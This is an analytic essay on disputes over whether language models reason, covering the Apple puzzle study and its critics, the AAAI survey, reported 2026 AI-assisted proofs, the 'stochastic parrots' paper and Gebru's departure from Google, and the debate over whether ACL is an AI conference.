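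Small errors could also add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, with eight disks in 8% and with ten disks in 0.003%. Its success rate seems to collapse, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. However, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle about two times in three. Shojaee and colleagues found that almost none of the solutions it explored at that size were right, so something about larger puzzles must make each move harder for the model.

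Lawsen's second objection, correctly, is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the simulator marked every such attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, but they explained the change by saying that the puzzle's "dynamics" shift at six pairs and did not plainly admit that the puzzles were impossible. They reply that their finding still holds because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

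The third objection is to making the models list every move. Lawsen instead asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. In Lawsen's view, a model that can write this program understands the solution, and listing the moves is only mechanical work. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is well known and was probably in the training data. They compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

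### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together in conversation did worse, often moving disks back and forth within the rules but making no progress. The study is small, with one model and ten attempts at each size, but it is direct evidence that answer length did not cause the failures.

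River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. Those puzzles have an easy solution, because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. But it easily solved puzzles with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for their three-pair puzzle. The early failure on which they had based their reply was therefore not common to all reasoning models.

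Later work split in the same way:

- *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. Its system breaks the task into single moves and has repeated calls to a language model vote on each one.
- *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found sharp collapses when it tested models from 2025 on nine kinds of puzzle.
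- *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeed at stacking blocks. They work out which blocks sit on top of each one they need and clear them stack by stack, which turns one enormous search into a series of short ones.

The million-move result shows that a system of language models can carry out a very long procedure, though not that one model can do so alone. To find out what goes wrong inside a single long answer, researchers have to distinguish choosing the wrong move, which suggests that the model has lost track of the method, from choosing the right move but recording the result wrongly, which suggests that it has lost track of the position. *LEAD* (2026) does this by giving the model the strategy and making it write down the position after every move.

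### Which part was about the word

By this stage, evidence had settled several questions. Some river puzzles were impossible. The length limit invalidated the largest Hanoi puzzles but did not cause the collapse at eight disks. Models could write the program, and systems built from them could execute it. It is still unclear why a single model's errors multiply as the puzzle grows, but more experiments can answer that.

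If both sides stopped using the word "reasoning", as Chalmers's test requires, they could agree that a 2025 model could produce the method for Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry it out by hand for 255 moves. Lawsen would still care more about finding the method, and Shojaee and colleagues about carrying it out without help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who reran the experiments, suspect that the remaining debate is a philosophical one about what constitutes reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* explicitly leaves that question to philosophers.

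*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning differently, as deriving information by combining or transforming what is available, through steps such as inference, calculation or keeping track of a changing state. It places reasoning on a continuum with recall. By that definition, a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks but fails with eight can reason up to a point.

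Linguists and psychologists in Barcelona and Berlin used a different, stricter standard, which was whether models reason as people do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models and 313 people short stories containing "if" sentences. In one, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. In strict logic, the promise leaves open whether Paul got the money, but people tend to infer that he did not. Some models followed the logic perfectly and missed the inference, which Morosi and colleagues count as accurate processing of rules but "not human-like reasoning". The Apple group had faulted models for failing to follow explicit rules, whereas these models failed a test of reasoning because they followed the rules of logic.

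The two groups' training may explain why they looked for different things, but it doesn't explain the dispute over the Apple paper, since people who build and test AI systems were on both sides.

### What the AAAI survey asked

A few months before the Apple paper, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society for the field, had asked its community what reasoning requires. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About two thirds came from academics and a fifth from students, and just over half came from North America. Nearly everyone listed AI as a main field, so the survey can't compare disciplines. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% of them, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. They marked the properties that a process needs before one can call it reasoning:

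- "Knowledge can be incorporated" (77.5%)
- "Explanations can be provided" (72.5%)
- "Involves multiple steps to arrive at a conclusion" (56.9%)
- "Guaranteed correctness of inference results/outcomes" (37.4%)
- "A formal system and solver is used" (23.7%).

Of the respondents, 44.7% agreed that "Reasoning involves a search process". Only three of the six properties of reasoning had majority support, so the experts agreed little on a definition. Most did not require guaranteed correctness, a test that a model would fail if it solved most puzzles but sometimes made mistakes. The published results on this topic don't include a question about whether language models reason.

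They were more willing to say what current systems lacked. About 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to symbols, as a proof checker does. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to count a system's techniques.

In the survey's most quoted result, according to AAAI, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. Two news reports narrowed this to language models: Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The narrower claim follows, since someone who doubts all current approaches together must doubt any one of them. But the result doesn't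 show that language models are a "dead end", because a method can be insufficient by itself and still be part of what works. Indeed, 77% of those who answered about reasoning rated combining learning with reasoning techniques as very important.

Live Science also reported that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality. The question came from *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the AAAI report, and only 36% of respondents answered it. The 79% represents about 135 people, or 28% of the sample. The chapter includes a warning about this self-selection. The 76% probably also covers only part of the sample.

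### The proofs of October and November 2026

The AAAI survey and the Apple paper predate the strongest evidence so far about what these systems can do. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

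A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

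The proofs can't have come from memory, because no earlier proofs existed. Guessing the conclusion correctly wouldn't have been enough either, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made an exception to their argument about tools in 2025. They wrote that tools become valuable when no program for solving the problem is known and finding one takes reasoning. That was the case with the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is relevant evidence by their own standard, even though a critic might say that the model did not reason unaided because Lean helped by rejecting bad steps.

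The proof meets the AAAI respondents' standards unevenly. It has an enormous number of steps, guaranteed correctness and a formal system behind it, but respondents valued the last two properties least. It does badly on explanation, which nearly three quarters of them required. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof also partly supports the 62% who expected symbolic techniques to be essential, since a symbolic checker certified the result, though it is unclear whether the checker amounts to half of the system.

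### Revising one's view

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The essay appeared a week before the Riemann proof, so that proof can't have been the cause. Patel is a commentator who interviews researchers, and one commentator's change of mind doesn't show how researchers' views are changing.

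Two weeks later, when the Riemann proof was already public, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Patel and Erdil forecast slightly different events, but their forecasts are far apart. Both concern what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from whether it reasons.

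People who accept the same proof can reasonably revise their views by different amounts. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that models can reason about problems unlike any in their training. If the sceptic thinks such a proof would be ten times as likely from a system that reasons in this way as from one that doesn't, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%. Another sceptic who also starts at 20%, but thinks that blind search with a proof checker could have found the proof just as easily, should stay at 20%. Records of the model's failed attempts might help to settle their disagreement about how the proof came about.

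The best argument for revising one's view is that a belief about what machines can't do is worth little if no achievement would count against it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on the eve of the announcement. When someone suggested that an AI proof was still several years away, Aaronson answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. The title mocks Bender's phrase, but many readers took it literally, so Aaronson added a note. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) goes further. Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours.

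It is less clear how the leading sceptics will respond. In 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. He compared the networks behind current systems to "a glorified lookup table". His complaint was that they represent concepts piecemeal and with gaps. A table of known answers does not contain the proof of an open conjecture, but a system with gaps could still be very good at mathematics.

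### Changing the criterion

Another response is to accept the achievement and ask for a different one. Tests measure reasoning only indirectly, so researchers should replace a test when they learn that a system can pass it without reasoning. Opponents call this moving the goalposts, and it can be an excuse. Shojaee and colleagues openly replaced competition problems because the answers might have been in the models' training data.

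People who credit the models with reasoning also change the criterion. When the models could not list the moves for Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen instead asked for a program to generate them. That request was reasonable, and so is asking whether a model that can prove theorems also understands what Mary's promise about the lawn implies.

A change of criterion is more credible if the new standard was published before the result and if people would meet it too. The demand for explanations meets the first condition, because AAAI's respondents endorsed it more than a year before the Riemann proof. It meets the second less clearly, since people who reason well often can't explain how they did it. Someone who began requiring a body or a sense of humour only after the proof appeared should have to explain why mathematics had seemed a good test until then.

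### Holding that performance was never the issue

Some critics have nothing to revise, because their objections never depended on what the systems could do. A day after the announcement, the blog Proofs and Prompts published the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The association objects to a value system that puts the technical validity of statements above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". It also doubted that any mathematician could be certain of the proof. The independent checks have answered that doubt, but the association's main complaint still stands because no human understands the document. Romero is far more enthusiastic, but agrees that people now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why.

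This complaint is about what *people* understand. A mathematician could make it and still believe that Claude fully understands the proof. So Yates and the association don't necessarily contradict each other, though they stress very different things about the same event in their field.

A parallel argument about the models draws on the Chinese room, which Shojaee and colleagues cite. In John Searle's story, a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook. If understanding means conscious grasp, a flawless proof is no evidence of it, just as a calculator's correct sums are no evidence that it grasps numbers. Grounding in perception is hardly relevant either, because people can't perceive mathematical objects such as the zeros of the zeta function. People who made the argument about conscious grasp when the models were weak can reasonably make it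 now.

But if performance can't show that a system reasons or understands, then failure can't show that it doesn't. Anyone who cited the collapse at eight disks as proof that the models were only imitating thought was treating performance as evidence, and so has to count the Riemann proof as evidence too. The argument also can't support predictions about what the systems will fail to do next.

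## The "stochastic parrots" dispute and the question of who counts as an expert

Aaronson's joke about stochastic parrots proving the Riemann hypothesis used a phrase that was then more than five years old. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The paper caused a dispute at Google before it was published. The phrase now stands for a view about understanding, but most of the paper is about other things.

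### What the 2021 paper claimed

Some of the paper's claims concern environmental harm. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. A single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also objected to how the harms and benefits are distributed. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

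The paper also makes claims about data and bias. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Another data set excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly sexual ones. This probably removed pornography, but also websites by and for gay and transgender people. The paper advised teams to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

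Bender and colleagues spent a few pages of their paper on the claim about understanding. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models pass tests designed to measure it. They cited the octopus argument and evidence that models do worse when researchers remove accidental cues from the tests. They summed up this view in the phrase "stochastic parrot".

Some of these claims could be true even if language models understand language. Such models could still use a great deal of energy and repeat stereotypes they learned from Reddit. The claim that research on beating language tests leads the field "down the garden path" depends on the claim that models don't understand language, because the effort would not be wasted if they were learning to understand it. The paper's warnings about harm depend only partly on that claim about understanding. In one of its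 examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Such mistakes are dangerous whether or not the software understands language, because the output is fluent and readers can't see the error.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter on 2 December 2020 that the company had forced her out (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Both sides agree that Google had asked her to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about nearly everything else, including whether she resigned.

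Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. In her account, a superior then called a meeting at about two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper. Nobody would tell her who had criticised it. Her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, and the company ignored her detailed reply.

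Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers then found that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave, on a date to be agreed, unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted. Google accepted this as her resignation.

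Gebru wrote on Twitter, "I hadn't resigned," Information Age reported. She said that she had set conditions and planned to discuss them after her holiday. Data Center Dynamics reported that, by her account, she had offered to resign after an appropriate time if Google refused further discussion. The two sides could agree that she made a conditional offer to leave later and that Google made her leave at once, but whether this is called a resignation determines who appears responsible for her departure.

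They would still disagree about whether Google had applied its normal standards. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found 128 references, including several to work on smaller models and on measuring bias. The draft argued that such efforts had not gone far enough. It is unclear whether Dean had these studies in mind.

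More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff and promised to restore their trust, but Gebru replied that his memo contained "no plans for accountability", according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). NDTV reported that the company ended an internal investigation with a plan to clarify how it approves papers. The conference had already accepted the "stochastic parrots" paper, which appeared in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, whom Google also dismissed. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, slides for a talk that September, Bender (2021) credited three more collaborators who do not appear on the published paper.

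### Two kinds of insider

*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) treats this episode as a dispute over whose knowledge counts. Its theory starts from a 1972 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton about the idea that members of a group have special access to knowledge about it. The strong version of this idea is that outsiders can't reach the same findings at all, and the weaker version is that insiders ask different questions.

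Tao and Varshney point out that "insider" can mean either someone who belongs to the community under study or someone from a group that has long dominated a profession. A black woman who studies how face recognition fails on black women is an insider in the first sense and an outsider in the second. When such researchers draw on their own experience of discrimination, the theory predicts that the rest of the field will question whether such experience is scientific knowledge.

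Tao and Varshney see two possible outcomes, both forms of Gieryn's boundary work. In *expulsion*, mainstream machine learning separates itself from research on society. In *expansion*, it widens to include knowledge from lived experience. They think expansion is more likely in the long run, with some backlash along the way.

To find out who does this research, they examined the authorship of 71,605 machine learning papers in the field's main online archive. Only 1.5% of the papers carried the label "computers and society". Software estimated each author's gender and ethnicity from their name. Women made up an estimated 21% of authors who had written no papers on society and 27% of those who had written only such papers. This difference appears within every ethnic group, which makes it fairly convincing, although most authors in both categories were men.

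The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. The estimated black share rises from 5.7% to 7.1% and the Hispanic share from 7.7% to 9.7%, but the white share rises too, because the Asian share falls from 37% to 27%. Among non-Asian authors, the black share would rise only from about 9.0% to 9.7% and the Hispanic share from 12.2% to 13.2%. Much of the apparent pattern could therefore arise because researchers in China and other Asian countries work on different topics. The method also confuses Hispanic names with southern European ones, as Tao and Varshney acknowledge, and a person's experiences can't be inferred from their name.

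### Gebru, LeCun and the charge of being "political"

Their main case dates from June 2020, when users of a program that sharpens blurred photographs found that it turned black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same program, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Gebru answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She told him to listen to people from marginalised groups and to the scholars who had explained this.

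Tao and Varshney interpret her reply as an attempt at expansion, and LeCun's tweet as drawing a boundary that excludes lived experience. But LeCun did not mention lived experience, so this reading infers a view of knowledge from a remark about one program. Tao and Varshney also note that Gebru had written about models that reproduce biases in their data. A simpler reading is that LeCun and Gebru were talking about different things and could both be right. LeCun was explaining why one program made faces white, and he could have tested that explanation by retraining the program. Gebru was talking about the causes of harm in general, which include the choice of problem and the prejudices of the people who label the data.

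The second case is Gebru's departure, which Tao and Varshney added after finishing their first draft. They say that Dean and his colleague Megan Kacholia objected to the paper's "decolonial" perspective, which criticises the dominance of Western views, because it replaced a purely technical analysis. In his email, Dean complained that the paper left out research on efficiency and bias. That may imply a preference for technical work, but the email contains no objection to the decolonial perspective or to other kinds of work.

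They also quote Bender, who tweeted that calling such scholarship "political" and "non-scientific" is a "gate-keeping move" that keeps science for the privileged. Dean's email uses neither word. The 2021 paper acknowledges that some technical choices are political, such as how to define "inappropriate" in software that detects inappropriate sexual messages. Any definition will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'. But research can have political content and still be accurate, so calling it "political" doesn't justify calling it "non-scientific".

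### How much two cases can show

The cases show that disputes of this kind occur, which is all that Tao and Varshney promise at the start. Their later claim that the case study "verified" the predictions is too strong. The exchange with LeCun happened before they collected their data, so the theory did not predict it in the ordinary sense. Gebru's departure came later and is a better test, but they chose it because it was a famous conflict, and both cases involve the same person. The theory also allows for both expulsion and expansion, so almost any result would be consistent with it, including the "little bit" of expansion and "healthy dose" of expulsion they report.

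Google's commercial interests provide a rival explanation. Its search engine used language models, and a company might block an embarrassing paper regardless of who wrote it or what kind of knowledge it used. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare this paper with an equally embarrassing but purely technical one from Google's established researchers. They could also collect every public dispute at a few conferences, including dull ones, and ask people who don't know the theory to judge which are about what counts as valid knowledge. The theory would gain support if disputes of that kind were more common when the critics were outsiders.

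### The Warwick controversy analysis

A University of Warwick team in the Shaping AI project used a broader method, controversy analysis, which maps who disputes what and with whom. In autumn 2021 the team asked British experts to name the most important AI controversies of the past ten years, including overlooked ones. It counted anyone as an expert who had experience of an issue and was committed to genuine debate. That definition includes people who know a system from living with its effects, so by adopting it the team had already taken a side in the dispute that Tao and Varshney describe.

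Facial recognition came up most often, and corporate research culture was also prominent, according to Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023). The respondents mostly named systems and companies, but they also named one person, Gebru. The team then chose five controversies for which respondents had cited a comparatively large number of research publications:

- the COMPAS software that American courts use to predict reoffending
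- the sharing of British patients' data with DeepMind
- the prediction of sexual orientation from photographs
- whether machine learning can achieve artificial general intelligence
- large language models, under the name "Stochastic Parrots".

A later record of the data, Shaping AI's *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*, lists facial recognition as a sixth.

Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) examined the parrots dispute using tweets from October 2020 to January 2022 that contained terms such as "stochastic parrots", along with the conversations around them. Team members marked each conversation as in scope, possibly in scope or out of scope, and sorted the relevant ones by topic. To find out who was talking, they took 1,000 random users from each controversy the study covered. They had an OpenAI language model assign each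 user to a category, such as "activism" or "tech industry", based on their Twitter biography, without giving it any examples labelled by people. Some categories overlap, including "scientist" and "research", so the results are approximate.

Researchers and people from the technology industry were the most prominent participants in the parrots dispute. Its main topics were corporate research culture, women in technology and the environment, not whether language models understand anything. So before ChatGPT, the treatment of the paper's authors and its claims about cost seem to have attracted more attention on Twitter than the claim its title now stands for, that language models don't understand language.

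The parrots dispute also had the longest chains of successive replies of the five disputes. Shaping AI did not publish a breakdown of who replied to whom, so the chains could be arguments between camps or discussions within them. Suppose industry sent and received 60% of the replies, and academics sent and received 40%. If profession made no difference to who replied to whom, 48% of replies would be between the two groups. If only 10% were, people would mostly be talking to their own group.

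In March 2023 about 35 British experts discussed the five cases at a workshop. They considered the parrots dispute important but hard to resolve, because a few companies control both the research and its use. According to Shaping AI, they also thought big firms might have become less willing to support research on ethics. Bender had feared such a "chilling effect" in 2020, but neither she nor the workshop participants measured it.

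### From particular settings to generative AI

The same project consulted experts in France, Germany and Canada as well as the United Kingdom between 2021 and 2023. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of controversy in the answers. Some were "frictions", in which a particular application caused trouble in a particular place, such as image recognition in everyday surroundings. Each of these had lasting links to a few specific topics. Controversies about generative AI such as ChatGPT had weak links to many topics. Poletti and colleagues describe a shift from "deep" controversies of the first kind to "wide" ones of the second. "Deep" here refers to how closely a dispute is tied to its topics, not to the length of reply chains.

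They see a drawback in this shift. When a dispute is about software in one city's schools, identifiable pupils, parents and teachers can organise and demand answers, but a dispute about ChatGPT involves the public in general. This also affects who counts as an expert. A parent may know better than any engineer how a school's camera system behaves, but it is harder to say whose experience gives them special knowledge of a system that hundreds of millions of people use.

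The British consultation took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, while the exercise as a whole continued after it, so part of the shift could be a difference between countries that answered at different times. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* questions the framework itself, arguing that public engagement with AI, as the media show it, is less a controversy about science and technology than a political conflict in another form.

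### How a title became a label

In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview recorded in October 2024, Bender says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was meant to make vivid how language models handle the form of language without its meaning. She now thinks that the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, conveys this better than the noun, since real parrots surely have inner lives. "Stochastic" means randomised according to probabilities, so the phrase never implied that models copy their training text word for word.

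She also recalls that the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020 most developers used language models inside other systems, for example to help a speech recogniser choose between similar-sounding words. The paper warned that readers would take generated text for the words of someone accountable, at a time when models rarely generated text for people to read. Chatbots have since made that use routine, and the warning has held up whether or not the paper's account of the models is correct.

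According to Bender, people who identified with AI took the phrase as an insult to the technology, then began to use it as an insult to other people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The American Dialect Society named "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". The organisers of the 2025 museum debate called one side "parrots". Even a sympathetic writer at the newsletter Cybernetic Forests has stepped back from the phrase when describing AI agents.

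### Seven parrots

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that discusses work from 2026, argues that the phrase "stochastic parrots" survives because nobody settled what it means. The essay separates seven meanings and judges each one.

| Meaning | Claim about language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only record which tokens tend to follow which | Dead |
| Optimisation artefact | Their skill is brittle and fails on unfamiliar material | Ill or dead |
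| Unreasoning | Their internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot revise beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social normative | They cannot be answerable for what they say | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack something no computation can supply | Unkillable |

The essay borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for the critics who share the phrase. They agree on a sentence but mean different things by it, which is the reverse of a verbal dispute. For example, a critic who expects brittle performance should want harder tests, while one who worries about accountability should want better laws. The essay adds that critics who lose the argument on one meaning can move to another without admitting it. That is possible, but showing that it happens would require examples of particular people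 doing it, and the essay attributes a fairly definite and testable view to Gary Marcus, the critic it discusses at most length.

The essay's author is unfair to the 2021 paper when discussing the Markovian meaning. He or she suggests that Bender and colleagues failed to realise how much the new models differed from older ones, which predicted a word from the few words before it. But Bender and colleagues draw this contrast in the paper, and say that transformers use much longer stretches of text and stay on topic for paragraphs. Their later statement that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is hard to reconcile, as a general claim, with Othello-GPT, unless a board that exists only inside the system doesn't count as a model of the world.

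Bender's explanation of the phrase supports the essay's main complaint. In the interview she says that it describes form without meaning, and also that a model has no inner life. The first claim is about grounding and the second is about conscious grasp, and a system could conceivably have one without the other. A defender can reply that both claims come from a single idea, that there is nobody behind the words who means them.

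That idea is closest to the social normative meaning, which the essay's author accepts as legitimate but regards as a claim about status, not ability. The 2021 paper leaves room for this reading in a footnote where it suggests asking whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. If a company accepted legal liability for every answer its chatbot gave, someone would be accountable, but the model itself would be unchanged, and whether it understood its answers would remain a separate question.

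### What boundary work cannot explain

Almost everyone in this dispute makes claims that also serve their interests. Google had a commercial reason to find fault with the draft. Linguists gain authority over AI if meaning depends on what linguists study. Bender thinks Altman's tweet belittles people so that he can make bigger claims for OpenAI's systems, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the vagueness of the phrase is useful to critics of AI. All of this could be true without making any of the claims false, because an argument such as the octopus one still depends on its premises.

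Lived experience also needs careful treatment as a source of expertise. Someone who uses websites run by gay people may be quicker to notice that a list of banned words would remove those sites from the training data. This fits the weaker version of Merton's doctrine, in which insiders ask different questions. Once someone has raised the point, anyone can check the list and get the same answer.

Interests matter more when outsiders can't see the evidence and have to rely on someone's word. Google did not reveal who had reviewed the draft. Suppose a company would block 90% of weak papers about its products and 80% of sound but embarrassing ones. Someone who initially thought a paper equally likely to be weak or sound should, on learning that the company blocked it, raise the probability that it is weak only from 50% to 53%. The company's motive makes its verdict nearly useless as evidence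 against the paper, but doesn't make it evidence for the paper. Reading the published version can't fully settle whether Dean's criticisms were fair, because Google's reviewers judged an earlier draft.

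## The dispute over whether computational linguistics is part of AI

Emily Bender was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2024, three years after the "stochastic parrots" paper appeared. That August, she told its annual meeting in Bangkok that "ACL is not an AI conference". The dispute that followed was partly about whether to call it one, but also about which papers reviewers should accept, which affects what researchers study.

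Computational linguists use computers to answer questions about language, while NLP researchers mainly build systems. Both have long published through the Association for Computational Linguistics and now rely heavily on machine learning, a field with its own large conferences.

### Bender's address

Bender (2024) contrasted two sets of questions in *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, the slides for the address. People in computational linguistics and NLP ask how languages differ, how to build tools for transcription or translation, and how well a technique works for a given task. People in AI ask how to build "thinking machines" that reason like humans or surpass them. She agreed that AI needs language processing but said that AI is not the only goal of language processing. She did not object to machine learning as a technique.

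In her view, trying to prove that a machine is intelligent leads to bad research. Researchers have to compare their systems with commercial models that outsiders can't examine. They also train on data sets so large that nobody can set aside test examples the model has never seen. She complained that reviewers dismiss papers that study one language in detail, make only limited claims or don't use large language models.

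The slides call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", but they contain no argument about whether models understand language. Someone who thinks a system produces form without meaning has little reason to study it to learn about meaning.

Bender also listed eight papers from that year's meeting that had nothing to do with "AI", including one on speech recognition for Mvskoke, a Native American language. Only two of the eight were in the main conference, and four were in the student workshop. This may mean such work is now marginal, but her list was a set of examples rather than a full count.

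### The replies by Goldberg and Mortensen

The NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agreed with Bender's title but called her picture of AI a straw man. In her slides, Bender attributed to AI the belief that people are destined to merge with machines. Goldberg wrote that some companies and individuals believe this, but that academic AI is not about it. He added that by Bender's definition, the leading AI conferences would not be AI conferences either.

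They disagreed more seriously about reasoning. When the field turned towards reasoning, Goldberg first thought that this work was no longer about language, but on reflection decided that it was. People reason in language, and they need reasoning to work out what a speaker intends, which is central to Bender's own account of meaning. This argument doesn't depend on models understanding anything. A researcher could think that models reason badly and still want to discuss their reasoning at a language conference.

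Goldberg also defended two of the practices that Bender had criticised. He argued that authors often need to compare a new method with the best closed models to make their case, and that reviewers are wrong to demand such a comparison only when it is irrelevant to a paper's claim. He also defended the use of large data sets, saying that they plainly help and that researchers should build better tools for inspecting them.

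But Goldberg wrote that ACL is not a computational linguistics conference either, and that such work belongs at a smaller society's meeting. David Mortensen, a computational linguist who publishes at ACL, answered both of them in ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?* Mortensen considers "AI" a marketing term that has covered everything from hand-written grammars to neural networks, so he thinks no conference could be about it. In his view, linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belong at ACL, which could keep its initials and become the Association for Computing and Language.

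Mortensen's experience supports part of Bender's complaint about reviewers. One reviewer gave one of Mortensen's papers a very low score because its machine learning techniques were well known, and missed that they settled a question about particular languages. Another attacked the same paper for ignoring linguistic theory. A senior reviewer then wrote a balanced assessment, and Mortensen concludes that claims that linguistics is being pushed out are exaggerated.

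None of the three proposed a budget, so the last row of the table is inferred from their other priorities.

| | Bender | Goldberg | Mortensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Work on languages, their speakers and tools for specific purposes | Any work on processing language, including reasoning | Linguistics, NLP and machine learning |
| Review | Reward limited claims, sound baselines and detailed analysis of errors | Ask for comparison with closed models where it bears on the claim | Accept old techniques if they answer a new question about language |
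| Fund | Documented data, open science and work with language communities | Tools for inspecting huge data sets, and uses in medicine and science | All three fields, with no order of priority |

Part of this dispute is about what "AI" means. Bender and Goldberg both deny that ACL is an AI conference, but Bender uses "AI" to mean a project to build and sell thinking machines, while Goldberg uses it to mean an academic field. Even if they stopped using the term, they would still disagree about closed models, huge data sets and whether research on reasoning belongs at the conference.

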